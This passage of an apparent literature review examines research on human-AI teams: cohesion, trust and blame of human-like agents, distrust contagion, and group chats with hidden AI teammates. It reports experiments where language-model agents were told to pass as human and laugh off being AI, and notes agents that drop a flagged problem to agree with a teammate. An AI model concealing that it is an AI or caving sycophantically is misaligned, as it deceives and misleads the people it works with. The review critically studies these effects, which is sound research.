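| *Unveiling Team Emergent States* | Two people, one AI | "AI system", not specified | After 20 minutes | Lower | Lower |
| Georganta and Ulfert, pairs | One person, one AI | Trained participant | At the start | – | Lower |
| Georganta and Ulfert, trios | Two people, one AI | Trained participant | At the start | – | Same |
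| Mutzner and colleagues | Three people, one AI | Program with fixed rules | At the start | No significant difference | – |

Timing is one possible explanation. Two people who have worked together for 20 minutes may already see themselves as a team, and an AI that arrives later has to fit in. In the trios, all three members started together, so none was a newcomer. If timing is the reason, experiments that include the AI from the start underestimate how much adding one disrupts an established team.

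How much a team needs the AI may also matter. The "AI" in the trios held a third of the information that the team had to combine, so members could not do well without it, whereas two people can brainstorm without a third. This fits Nass and colleagues' guess that a team label is effective when members depend on each other. Dependence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because designers in pairs needed the "AI" even more and still identified less with their team. The contradiction could also be due to chance, given the small samples of 67 and 106 teams.

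Mutzner and colleagues' participants felt part of a group even though they saw the labeled AI more as a tool than as a teammate. In the survey, they also found it trustworthy, fair and part of the team. In the groups with a labeled AI, people who reported more trust cooperated more, putting more into the shared pot (b = 7.33, p = 0.006), while people who were more accepting of AI in general put in less (b = −5.76, p = 0.001).

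A company that surveys its staff's attitudes to AI may therefore learn little about how they will treat each other once an AI agent joins the team. But these findings are correlations, and players may have reported more trust because they saw others cooperate. The second result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' comment that algorithm aversion can reduce contributions.

The AI teammates in these experiments did not differ in warmth or quality of work, so when cohesion falls, a company cannot use the results to decide what to change.

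### Warmth, competence and accepting a newcomer

*Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes people accept an AI newcomer. It uses a model from research on human newcomers, which separates three ways a team can be open to a new member. "Reflection" means changing the team's routines to make room for the newcomer. "Knowledge utilization" means recognizing and using what the newcomer knows. "Psychological acceptance" means liking, trusting and valuing the newcomer. The distinction matters because a team can use an AI's answers every day without regarding it as a member.

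They then asked how each of these depends on the agent's perceived warmth and competence. Earlier research gave conflicting predictions. People adopt a technology mainly when they think it is useful, which suggests that competence should matter more. But when they choose human colleagues, they put more weight on warmth, and prefer "lovable fools" to "competent jerks". How people weigh the two in an AI newcomer may therefore indicate whether they judge it as equipment or as a colleague.

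Harris-Watson and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, each participant watched a video of one of eight AI teammates and imagined adding it to a team. In the second, teams in a laboratory worked with an AI that a hidden person controlled. In both studies, warmth and competence affected how open people were to the newcomer. Competence was especially important for using the agent's knowledge and for psychological acceptance. The result for acceptance is surprising because it is the most emotional of the three responses (reflection, knowledge use and acceptance), so warmth might be expected to predict it better. In their abstract, the researchers do not identify either quality as more important for reflection.

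In the laboratory study, people who accepted the AI also thought their team was more viable, meaning more likely to succeed in the long run. This suggests that an AI's competence may help hold a team together as well as help it finish its task. If so, improving an agent's work could strengthen cohesion more than making it friendlier.

Perceived competence and warmth are people's opinions of the agent, and someone who has already accepted an agent may rate it as more competent for that reason. The mediation analysis of self-rated performance has the same weakness. Competence and warmth also overlap, because the researchers' definition of warmth includes helpfulness. An agent that gives a correct answer at the right moment may seem both competent and warm, so better output could raise perceived warmth too. A weaker effect of warmth therefore does not show that an agent's manner is unimportant.

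The video study needs particular caution because its participants only watched an agent and imagined working with it, and Zhou and colleagues' results cast doubt on that method. The laboratory teams are better evidence on this point because their members had worked with the AI they were judging.

### An agent that only helps the team get along

A team may also react to the job an agent does, whatever the agent's manner. In the doctoral dissertation *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, Larson (2021) tested this with 149 people in 63 teams. The teams worked on survival problems and creative tasks, first without an AI and then for two more rounds with an agent called Vero. A hidden person played Vero from a script, with animations on the screen.

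In each team, Larson randomly assigned Vero to do "taskwork" (contributing to the problem itself), "teamwork" (helping the members to work together) or both. Comparing the teams where Vero did both with the teamwork-only teams isolates the effect of adding taskwork, and comparing those same teams with the taskwork-only teams isolates the effect of adding teamwork.

Teams preferred a version of Vero that did taskwork to one that did only teamwork, and teams with the teamwork-only version had less positive processes and outcomes. Larson attributes this to the missing taskwork rather than a dislike of teamwork from a machine, because teams did not object to teamwork when Vero also helped with the problem. People seem willing to let an agent organize or encourage them if it also does some of the work.

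Larson's experiment is more useful to a company than the ratings of warmth and competence, because Larson assigned the agent's job at random instead of asking people what they thought of it. However, it did not test quality, because Vero either contributed to the problem or did not, and no team had a Vero that contributed badly. With about 21 teams for each job, the experiment could also detect only fairly large differences.

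Larson's dissertation is probably not independent of the work by Harris-Watson and colleagues, which Larson co-wrote. Larson also had 365 online workers watch one of eight robot videos and imagine the robot joining a team they had once belonged to. In both projects, a hidden person then controlled an AI newcomer in a laboratory team, so the projects may share participants as well as methods.

All of Larson's teams first worked without Vero, as the pairs did before their third member arrived, but none received a human newcomer. Any change between the first round and the later ones could therefore come from practice, tiredness or having a new member of any kind. People might also have been just as annoyed by a person who joined their team, coordinated the discussion and never offered an idea.

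## Trust and blame after a human-like agent fails

Larson's teams never had an agent that gave bad advice. Most companies will have one, because no agent is always right, and they may hope that a face and a friendly voice will keep staff from giving up on it after a few mistakes. People who lose faith in an agent can ignore its advice, and they can blame it when the work goes wrong. Gall and Stanton (2024) measured both in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*. They also gave their agents military ranks to see whether people treat human-looking superiors and subordinates as differently as they treat a boss and an employee.

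### Six agents in an air-traffic game

Gall and Stanton analyzed data from 31 unpaid adults in Australia, who each played 24 short missions of a simple air-traffic game. Players guided aircraft to a landing strip while avoiding collisions and a zone of enemy fire. A program acting as their teammate suggested routes, and players could accept a suggestion with a click, reject it, ignore it or steer the aircraft themselves.

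Every player had a two-star rank. The teammate had one, two or three stars, which made it a subordinate, a peer or a superior. It also looked either human or mechanical. The human-like version was a drawn man in an army-green shirt marked "AI", who greeted the player in a synthetic voice, and the machine-like version was silent. Each player had four missions with each of the six resulting teammates. The missions were easy (four aircraft) or hard (up to eight), and the aircraft carried passengers or supplies. On a seven-point scale, players rated the human-like agents 4.76 for human likeness and the machine-like ones 2.03.

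All six teammates had the same error rates, 10% false positives and 10% false negatives. The missions varied in difficulty, but none was designed to fail, and participants were asked about blame after every mission, whatever the outcome. The experiment can therefore show whether people are more forgiving of a human-like agent that is usually right, but not of one that is often wrong.

### More trust, but not for every agent

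Gall and Stanton counted each accepted suggestion as trust, and each rejected or ignored suggestion or switch to manual control as a lack of trust. Players accepted 1,688 times out of 8,195. At the model's baseline, they accepted an estimated 23% of suggestions from a machine-like agent and about 31% from a human-like one (odds ratio for machine-like versus human-like 0.68, 95% interval 0.57 to 0.82).

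But the 0.68 figure applies only to the three-star agents, because the model lets the effect of human likeness vary with rank and cargo. Combining the published coefficients gives the odds for the other agents. Values below 1 mean that players accepted more from the human-like agent.

| Agent's rank | Passengers on board | Supplies on board |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars (superior) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
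| Two stars (peer) | 0.90 | 1.49 |
| One star (subordinate) | 0.49 | 1.02 |

When the cargo was supplies, looking human gave a subordinate agent no advantage, and players accepted more advice from a machine-like peer than from a human-like one. Perhaps people want a human-like adviser mainly when lives are at stake, though Gall and Stanton did not predict this. An earlier experiment they cite, which used the same simulation, found no significant effect of human likeness on trust.

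The intervals are also too narrow because the regression treats the 8,195 choices as independent, when 31 people made about 264 each. Oddly, the researchers recorded 3,231 choices with three-star agents and 2,235 with one-star agents, although players had equally many missions with each rank. If every manual correction counted as a separate refusal, a player who was simply busier would look less trusting.

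Players accepted more advice from low-ranking agents. The odds were 1.53 times as high for a one-star as for a three-star agent when both looked human, and 1.68 times as high when both looked mechanical. Gall and Stanton had expected the opposite for human-like agents and no difference for machine-like ones. Rank may not have been the cause. Asked after each mission whether the teammate was a leader or a follower, players rated all six agents nearly the same, between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7 (p = 0.92). The researchers suspect that these ratings reflected how the agent had performed. The human-like agents also had different hair and eyes at each rank, so players may have preferred a particular face.

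### Who gets the blame

After each mission, players rated two statements on a seven-point scale, including "I hold my partner responsible for any errors that we made on this task". Averaged over all missions, they blamed the three-star human-like agent 0.62 points more than the one-star human-like agent (95% interval 0.09 to 1.15). On hard missions, the difference was 0.92 points. Average blame for human-like agents rose from 2.93 at one star to 3.25 at two and 3.55 at three, while blame for machine-like agents stayed between 3.01 and 3.22.

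Human-like and machine-like agents received similar blame overall, averaging about 3.2 and 3.1 respectively. The "blamed less" in the paper's title refers to the human-like subordinate. On hard missions, players blamed it 0.73 points less than the machine-like subordinate. Most of that gap came from missions with passengers (2.74 against 3.92), and the difference was much smaller on missions with supplies (3.58 against 3.87).

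Gall and Stanton explain the results with the CASA theory. In an earlier study, people read about a company strategy that a boss and an employee had carried out together, and they blamed the boss more. Gall and Stanton argue that a human-like face leads people to blame higher-ranked software more too. Some players' comments fit this, such as "Expected more from 3-star agents". This is close to the prediction that human cues raise expectations and make failure more disappointing, but here the expectations came from rank. However, earlier robot experiments, which Gall and Stanton also cite, found that people blamed robot supervisors more than robot peers or subordinates. One of these experiments included both human-like and mechanical-looking robots, so people may blame higher-ranked agents more whatever the agents look like.

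The researchers use power distance, the extent to which people accept that superiors should decide without being questioned, to explain why players resisted advice from superiors. Participants scored low on it, averaging 2.91 out of 7. But the researchers do not report whether players with higher scores followed three-star agents more, so the explanation rests only on the group's average.

According to the abstract, people also accepted more blame themselves when working with human-like, low-ranking agents, but the researchers did not measure self-blame. Both statements are only about the partner, and a player who does not blame the partner may blame the enemy fire or nobody.

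### Advice that gets steadily worse

Gall and Stanton kept their agents' error rates constant. In three earlier experiments, reported in *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016), people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers call trust resilience. The effect was larger when people were more uncertain. When the agents also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, for example by apologizing, the differences between them largely disappeared. A company that wants people to be patient with its agent may get much of the benefit from a well-written apology, without making the agent look human.

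Cohen, Demir and colleagues (2021) note in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that people at first trusted the less human-looking of the three advisers more, so trust in the computer had more room to drop. If trust in the computer drops from 8 to 4 and trust in the human-like agent drops from 6 to 4 (the numbers are invented), the human-like agent loses half as much trust but ends up no more trusted. A smaller drop is an advantage only if the human-like agent also ends up more trusted, or if a sudden loss of trust is itself harmful, as when a team abandons a useful agent overnight.

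Later results are mixed. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate the finding with 60 people who guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words. In each trial, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then decided. The four agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their recommendations went from always right to always wrong in four steps. Trust declined differently across the agents, but the researchers found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

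This replication may have given resilience little chance to appear. If the words were divided evenly, each agent made only six recommendations at each level of reliability, so its reliability fell steeply. Participants also worked with all four agents, so after the first became unreliable, they may have been watching for the next to do the same.

Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which a more human-like game adviser raised the trust that people reported but not how often they acted on its advice. In *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a doctoral thesis based on video studies, Haresamudram (2025) concluded that users deciding whether to trust an agent may rely less on its human-like looks and behavior than on its performance. The puzzle-team results are consistent with this, since a human voice did not significantly raise trust in an agent that gave false clues.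 A human-like appearance probably makes people more patient with an agent in some settings, but the effect is too inconsistent for a company to count on.

### When lasting trust does harm

Even where the effect is real, it helps a team only if the agent's errors are rare. How rare depends on what an error costs. Suppose that accepting a good recommendation gains the team 1 point and accepting a bad one loses it 4. If the agent is right with probability p, then on average

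value of accepting = (p × 1) − ((1 − p) × 4)

The expected gain from accepting a recommendation is positive only when p is above 0.8. Suppose a human-like face leads people to accept eight more recommendations in every hundred, about the gap at the baseline of Gall and Stanton's model. On average, the team gains 4 points from those eight if the agent is right 90% of the time and loses 4 if it is right 70% of the time. If an accepted mistake lost the team nine points instead of four, the team would gain nothing on average even with an agent that is right 90% of the time.

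Gall and Stanton's players followed only about a fifth of the advice from agents with fairly low error rates, so they probably trusted the agents too little. More trust might well have helped them, although Gall and Stanton do not report whether players scored higher with the agents they trusted more.

The danger is clearer in de Visser and colleagues' experiments, where the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust held up were slower to notice or slower to act on what they noticed. Trust was also more resilient when people were more uncertain, which is when they are least able to check the advice. People may therefore trust a human-like agent longest on tasks where its mistakes are hardest to catch.

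If staff blame an agent less because it seems like a junior colleague, they may also report fewer of its errors, and its maintainers could then take longer to fix them. None of these experiments tested this.

### How distrust passes from one member to another

People also form opinions of an agent from what their colleagues say about it. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They asked how people reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. A teammate whom others found trustworthy could pass on either trust or distrust. So an agent's credibility may depend partly on who complains about it first, and a respected colleague's complaint could outweigh a good record. The interviews help explain how this happens,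 but they do not measure how much anyone's trust changed.

Many of the same researchers then ran a laboratory experiment, *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They linked pairs of teams, each made up of two people and an AI, and had them fly simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people formed their opinion by working with the AI, while across teams they relied more on hearsay, and negative hearsay was especially influential. People also favored their own team when judging whoever spread the opinion.

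The sample was small, with forty people forming only ten pairs of linked teams, and members of linked teams influenced each other by design. But the asymmetry is plausible and could be rational. If people already expect an agent to work most of the time, they learn much more from hearing that it failed than from hearing that it worked again. In a company, one team's bad week with an agent could therefore discredit it in departments that have hardly used it.

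Lower trust in an AI teammate may not worsen the team's results. Wen Duan's CV lists a related paper under review, *(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion*, whose title suggests that opinions of the AI spread between teammates without changing how well they worked.

Distrust of an AI teammate also seems mostly not to spread to human teammates. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (2023), Schelble and colleagues had an AI teammate act unethically. This lowered nearly every measure of trust in the AI, although trust returned to its first-mission level by the third mission. It mostly did not affect people's trust in their human teammate. Trust in either teammate was not significantly related to individual performance. The lack of much effect on trust in the human teammate is some evidence against the idea from the puzzle teams that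 a bad agent can make people less sure of each other, though an unethical act is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer.

### Calling the pilot "it"

The way people talk may show that an agent is losing credibility before anyone asks them about it. Cohen and colleagues studied 44 people in 22 teams. In each team, a navigator and a photographer worked with a "synthetic" pilot to photograph targets from a remotely piloted aircraft. A trained experimenter secretly played the pilot over text chat, using a limited vocabulary. The teams flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions a week or two apart, so they spent far longer with their agent than the puzzle or brainstorming teams did. The researchers scheduled failures in nearly every mission. Sometimes a display broke, and sometimes the pilot gave wrong information or did the wrong thing. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made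 the pilot fly toward enemy territory while claiming to follow orders.

Two experimenters coded the chat messages, counting "he", "she", "please" and questions about the pilot's feelings as treating the pilot like a person, and "it" or "synthetic agent" as treating it like an object. Objectifying language increased between the first mission and the last (p = 0.004). Personifying language was lower in the eighth and ninth missions than in the second, then rose again during the cyberattack.

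These changes are weak evidence. The overall tests for differences between missions were not significant (p = 0.13), and Cohen and colleagues then compared individual missions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten missions and two kinds of talk give 90 possible comparisons, and four or five of those would be significant by chance. The researchers reported seven significant differences and call the analysis exploratory.

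The photographers' trust in the pilot also fell from the first session to the second (p = 0.048), but the navigators' trust did not clearly change. Photographers had to negotiate height and speed with the pilot, while navigators mostly sent it information. The researchers think working more closely with the agent gave the photographers more reason to adjust their opinion of it. Team members may therefore come to disagree about an agent, with those who depend on it most losing trust first.

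A 2025 analysis of what appear to be the same 44 people compared the two kinds of talk with questionnaire answers. People who talked about the pilot more as an object found it less trustworthy and less human. Talking about it as a person was unrelated to either rating, and the researchers suggest that people do this simply because it makes communication easier. A staff member who says "please" to an agent has not necessarily accepted its advice, but a growing habit of calling it "the system" may be worth a manager's attention. The correlation does not show which came first, though. People may start saying "it" because the agent has let them down, or they may judge it more harshly because they always saw it as a machine.

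Neither kind of talk was significantly related to the team's performance. If the researchers compared whole teams, they had only 22, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.42 to be significant and they could easily have missed a moderate link.

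## AI teammates with a persona in group discussions

An agent whose answers are all correct can still lose a team's goodwill by putting people down, or by talking so much that they stop answering one another. Two recent experiments tested language-model agents that joined groups of three as ordinary members and discussed a problem by text chat. Unlike the Puzzle Master, which had six recorded clues, these agents could respond to what people had just written, and each had a persona that shaped its responses.

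### Hidden teammates who agree or object

In the larger experiment, researchers recruited 905 people online and did not tell them that AI was involved. Some groups had three people, some had two people and one AI, and some had one person and two AIs. Everyone appeared under a neutral name such as Kevin or Stuart.

Each group worked on one of three tasks. In the analytical task, members ranked twelve items by their value for surviving a plane crash in a frozen forest. In the ethical task, they decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. In the creative task, they invented a film plot. Members worked alone, chatted for ten minutes, then worked alone again, so the researchers could measure what each person gained from the discussion.

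The researchers told every agent to pass as human by writing casually, keeping messages under about 20 words, making occasional spelling mistakes and laughing off any suggestion that it was an AI. To stop agents from dominating, the software limited each one to an average of about one message every 50 seconds, or roughly twelve per discussion, and no more than three in a row.

Agents with the supportive persona praised suggestions, thanked people, asked for their views and disagreed gently. Agents with the contrarian persona challenged or dismissed suggestions, interrupted any emerging agreement and sometimes sounded annoyed or indifferent. The researchers call both personas constructive, but the model replies they gave the contrarian agent included "whatever" and "idc" ("I don't care"), which a good devil's advocate would not say. The experiment compares friendly agreement with fairly rude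 disagreement, so it cannot show how people would react to an agent that objected politely.

### How rarely people spotted the AI

After the task, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or that they were not sure. They judged 31% of the AI teammates to be AI, but also 28% of the human teammates, so their judgment that a teammate was AI was hardly any evidence that it was. They judged 52% of the AI teammates and 56% of the human teammates to be human.

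The researchers combined each person's answers into a detection score:

detection = share of AI teammates identified + share of human teammates identified − 1

A score of 1 means that someone got everything right, and 0 is supposed to mean that they guessed. Applying the formula to the overall percentages gives 0.31 + 0.56 − 1 = −0.13. The score is negative because the researchers counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, and people chose it about one time in six. It does not mean that people did worse than chance.

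### What the coefficients mean

The researchers report that one contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.671 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.856, while one supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.590. If scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of people in all-human groups felt safer than the average person with a contrarian AI. On the same assumption, the average group with a contrarian AI had a worse discussion than about 80% of all-human groups, and the average group with a supportive AI had a better one than about 72%.

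In the creative task, the median raw total for psychological safety was about 40 with supportive AI and 35 with one contrarian AI, on a scale from 7 to 49. The median raw score for discussion quality was 3.67 in all-human groups and between 3.00 and 3.33 in groups with contrarian AI, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers present the coefficients as general effects of the personas, but each one applies only to the creative task. Their model has this form:

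score = baseline + task + type of group + (task × type of group)

The baseline is an all-human group doing the creative task. In such a model, the coefficient for a type of group is its gap from all-human groups in the baseline task, and the last term adjusts that gap for the other tasks. Subtracting the published averages for all-human groups gives the gap for each task:

| Gap from all-human groups, in standard deviations | Creative | Ethical | Analytical |
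|---|---|---|---|
| One contrarian AI: psychological safety | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| One contrarian AI: discussion quality | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| One contrarian AI: satisfaction | −0.41 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| One supportive AI: psychological safety | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| One supportive AI: discussion quality | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| One supportive AI: satisfaction | +0.09 | +0.12 | −0.02 |

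A single contrarian AI clearly did harm only in the creative task, perhaps because dismissing someone's film plot feels more personal than questioning where a compass belongs in a ranking. However, the evidence that the harm differs between tasks is only suggestive, because the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When one person faced two contrarian AIs, psychological safety was lower in all three tasks, by 0.58 to 0.88. A supportive AI also improved discussion quality consistently across tasks, so this finding is firmer than the harm from one contrarian AI.

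Satisfaction fell by 0.41 with one contrarian AI in the creative task. This would be significant on its own (p = 0.035), but the researchers multiplied the smallest of their 18 p values by 18 to guard against chance findings, which raised it to 0.627. This correction is strict, and the questionnaire may also have been too blunt to detect a difference because it includes statements about teamwork in general, such as whether online teamwork promotes creativity. Satisfaction may therefore have fallen, but the experiment does not establish this.

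### Who felt unsafe, and whose discussion improved

The psychological safety questionnaire covers the team as a whole. One item is whether anyone on the team would deliberately undermine the respondent's efforts. A person with a dismissive AI teammate called Kevin could truthfully answer yes while feeling safe with the other human. The lower scores therefore show that one unpleasant member makes a team feel less safe, but not that the people became warier of each other.

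The discussion quality scores have a similar problem. Two raters, who did not know which groups contained an AI, scored the transcripts for how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and moved toward a conclusion, and their scores agreed closely. But the researchers do not report removing the AI's messages first, and the lowest engagement score is for discussions in which members ignore or dismiss ideas. The researchers had instructed the contrarian AI to do this, and the supportive AI to ask questions and build consensus. Part of each effect may therefore come from the AI's own messages, and the people may have talked to each other much as they would have anyway.

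The researchers also tested whether the agents' vocabulary explained the effect, using software that counts words in categories such as positive emotion and conflict. It explained only about 0.09 of the 0.65-point fall in safety between groups with only supportive agents and groups with only contrarian ones. The researchers suggest that timing, interruptions or violated expectations explain the rest. Counting words may also be a poor way to detect contempt, since a phrase like "Sure, whatever" contains no hostile word.

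### Agreeable is not the same as accurate

The personas made little difference to how much people improved between their first and second attempts at a task, except in the survival ranking. There, people who had talked with one contrarian AI improved 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups (corrected p < 0.001), and people with two supportive AIs improved 0.62 more (corrected p = 0.029).

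The exception matters because the ranking task is the only one of the three with an expert answer to check against. In that task, the contrarian AI seems to have helped people's judgment most, while raters liked the discussions with the supportive AI best. The researchers connect this to studies of human groups, where structured dissent can improve problem solving when a problem has a demonstrable solution.

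The agent's knowledge, rather than its dissent, could explain the gain. The survival exercise and its expert ranking have been in print since at least 1987, so the answer may well have been in the language model's training data. People in every type of group with an AI improved more than people in all-human groups. The 0.46 gap between one contrarian and one supportive AI was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.126). Nobody tested whether the effect of stubbornness depends on the agent being right, but a stubborn agent with the right answer would probably pull a group toward it more strongly than an accommodating one, and a stubborn agent with a wrong answer could pull the group away from the right answer.

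Agreeableness is a known weakness of AI agents in teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which presents a benchmark of current models, describes runs in which a model pointed out a problem and then went along with what a teammate was pushing for. Members of a real team might well rate such an agent as supportive. In the hidden-persona experiment, praise had no downside because the supportive agent never had to choose between being pleasant and preventing a bad decision.

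### The ethics of concealment

The researchers call the gap between the AI's influence and people's awareness of it a "social blindspot". They worry that people cannot reflect on or contest an influence they do not recognize. Since a few lines of instruction were enough to change how safe people felt, the researchers argue that choosing a persona is a way of governing a group, and that institutions should treat it as seriously as data and the choice of model.

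They also argue that telling people about the AI would not be enough. They think developers should restrict an agent's default tone, especially to prevent persistent contrarianism where people need to feel safe. Agents that challenge people should also repair the damage, for example by softening objections and drawing out quieter members. The researchers want organizations to test agents for their effect on team climate as well as for accuracy, and suggest that users help design the agents they will work with.

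The argument about disclosure goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers never told anyone who the AI was. They rely on a comparison that adjusts for people's detection scores, in which the effect of one contrarian AI on safety stayed almost the same (−0.670). But hardly anyone could tell AI from human, so high scores were probably often lucky guesses, and adjusting for them provides little evidence about people who know for certain. Those people might shrug off a rude remark from software, or resent it more.

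A second analysis, meant to show that the gap between personas holds for participants who are good at detecting the AI and those who are bad at it, looks unreliable. In an appendix, the researchers report the same gap in satisfaction, 43.08 points, for every task and both levels of detection. Six identical gaps are implausible, and 43 is about the average total score on the questionnaire, so they probably reported an average instead of a difference. They also describe the detection score as a measure of depression, perhaps because it has the same initials as the Beck Depression Inventory.

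Concealing the AI's identity also limits what a company can learn from the results, because staff usually know which of their teammates is an AI. The experiment is a better guide to group chats or online forums where an agent poses as a person. The findings suggest that most people in those settings would not realize the agent was an AI, but that its manner would still affect them.

### A talkative peer in a mountain rescue

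Nia Nixon and colleagues examined a different kind of harm in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), asking whether an AI teammate changes how the humans on a team respond to each other. Sixteen teams had two undergraduates and one AI, and seventeen had three undergraduates. Each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat for 18 minutes and received new information partway through.

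In *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the consultant Scott Graffius (2026) identifies the agent as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google language model, with a fixed peer persona called "Clever Lamarr". The researchers limited each reply to 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 words. Graffius counts 80 students, but sixteen teams of two and seventeen of three make 83, so either the figure is rounded or a few students dropped out of the analysis.

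### Group Communication Analysis

Nixon and colleagues measured the conversations with Group Communication Analysis, software that calculates from a transcript how each member of a group takes part. Dowell, Nixon and Graesser introduced it in *Group communication analysis* (2018) to identify the roles people take in discussions, such as leading, following, adding information or echoing it. Nia Nixon published that paper as Nia Dowell. According to *Role Model*, an article from the School of Education at the University of California, Irvine, the software works on video calls and meetings as well as online chats.

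The software works through a transcript in five steps:

1. It puts the messages in order and records who sent each one.
2. It turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. The 2018 version learned these from which words tend to occur together in a large body of text, so messages about the same subject have vectors pointing in similar directions.
3. It compares each message with the few that came before it. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, close to 1 for messages on the same subject and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
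4. It averages these similarities for every pair of members, and for each member's messages compared with their own earlier ones.
5. It splits each message into a part that earlier messages already covered and a part that is new.

Six measures come out of these steps. The last column of the table shows what Nixon and colleagues found, as Graffius reports it.

| Measure | Calculation | Teams with an AI |
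|---|---|---|
| Participation | Member's share of messages minus an equal share | Highest for the AI |
| Responsivity | Similarity of a member's messages to others' recent ones | Lower between people |
| Social impact | Similarity of others' later messages to a member's | Lower for people where the AI dominated |
| Internal cohesion | Similarity of a member's messages to their own earlier ones | Highest for the AI |
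| Newness | New part ÷ (new part + part already covered) | Lowest for the AI |
| Communication density | Length of the vector ÷ number of words | Lowest for the AI |

Suppose three of Leo's messages have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to what Maya has just written (all the numbers are invented). Leo's responsivity to Maya is their average, 0.4. If one of Leo's messages has a covered part of length 0.8 and a new part of length 0.6, its newness is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43. A message that only repeats earlier points has a newness of 0. If the AI sends half of all messages in a group of three, its participation is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, and the two students, if equally active, each have about −0.08.

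Clever Lamarr talked the most, kept returning to its own points and added the least. The students responded less to what their human teammates wrote, and they felt less included in the group and lower in status. They also felt less valued in teams where the AI wrote more of the chat. All of this began almost immediately.

Graffius describes the direction of these differences but not their size. Given the sample size, a difference had to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be significant if the researchers compared team averages, or about 0.45 if they compared individual students. The significant differences were therefore at least moderate in this sample. They may be smaller in a larger one, because small experiments mostly detect effects that chance has exaggerated.

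### Did the students really stop listening to each other?

Responsivity measures overlap in subject matter, so it only roughly indicates whether people are listening to each other. The software may find little similarity between a teammate's message and a direct reply such as "No, that can't be right", yet give a high score to someone who repeats a teammate's phrase without thinking. Students who picked up the AI's vocabulary, as the puzzle teams did, would therefore look more responsive to the AI whether or not they valued its contributions.

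A talkative AI could also lower the score between two students even if they answer each other as carefully as ever. The software compares a message with the few just before it. If an AI posts after almost every human message, the other student's last remark is further back, and the conversation has usually moved on since then. The low density of the AI's messages may also be partly due to their length, because longer messages tend to have less meaning per word.

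Graffius points out another problem, which is that the teams with an AI had two students and the others had three. A student with two human teammates has twice as many people to get recognition from as a student with one. Belonging might have been just as low in teams of two students without an AI, but the experiment had no such teams. The study of brainstorming teams described earlier, which found lower cohesion when the third member was an AI, also lacked this comparison.

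Nixon and colleagues did not vary how much the AI talked, so the link between its dominance and feeling undervalued is a correlation. An agent that fills silences will talk most in teams where the students are shy or bored, and those students may feel less valued for reasons unrelated to the AI. The teams with an AI also included only three men, so the researchers repeated some analyses with women only, and they cannot say whether men would react the same way. Graffius also notes that the researchers had no strong measure of decision quality, so it is unclear whether the loss of responsiveness made the rescue plans worse.

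### Talking too much is a choice of design

Several other analyses have found AI teammates to be long-winded. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compared teams of two people and an AI with teams of three people. Turns were spread about as evenly in both, but words were spread significantly less evenly in teams with an AI. The paper cites earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human ones. The AI also often endorsed what people had said, while people rarely endorsed the AI and acknowledged each other instead.

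A 2025 study that also used Group Communication Analysis found that AI teammates tended to take charge of planning and decisions but stayed socially detached and pushed their points repetitively. Their human teammates used more social language and seemed to take on the job of keeping the group together. This suggests that an AI doesn't simply make a conversation less warm, although people who do all the social work while the AI plans could still feel unappreciated. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found that people who write advertisements with an AI partner talk more about the task and less about each other, but in that study the AI was their only partner.

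Agents that keep their messages short and wait their turn seem to crowd people out less. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment with similar hidden supportive and contrarian agents, in which even the contrarian agent did not appear to reduce participation. People sent a median of 10 messages in all-human groups, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one (p = 0.263). The median scores for how evenly people contributed, where 1 means perfectly equal, were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.88 (p = 0.684). Message counts don't show whether people were replying to each other or to the AI, though, and the loss that Nixon and colleagues report is in replies between people.

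Clever Lamarr is one weak agent with one set of instructions, and models still differ a great deal as teammates in late 2026. On the benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.2 and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. A stronger model would probably have contributed more to the rescue discussion. But it might also have talked more, and students might have found it even harder to feel needed next to an agent that is usually right.

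### Seeming human, behaving badly or adding little

The hidden-persona experiment is good evidence that seeming human does not harm a group by itself. Both personas followed the same rules for passing as human, and people mostly failed to identify either as AI, yet only the contrarian one lowered psychological safety. The contrarian's bad behavior better explains that harm. Seeming human may still have made the behavior hurt more, as Matthews and colleagues would predict, because people look for a motive behind a human's rudeness. Testing this would require a contrarian agent that everyone knows is a machine.

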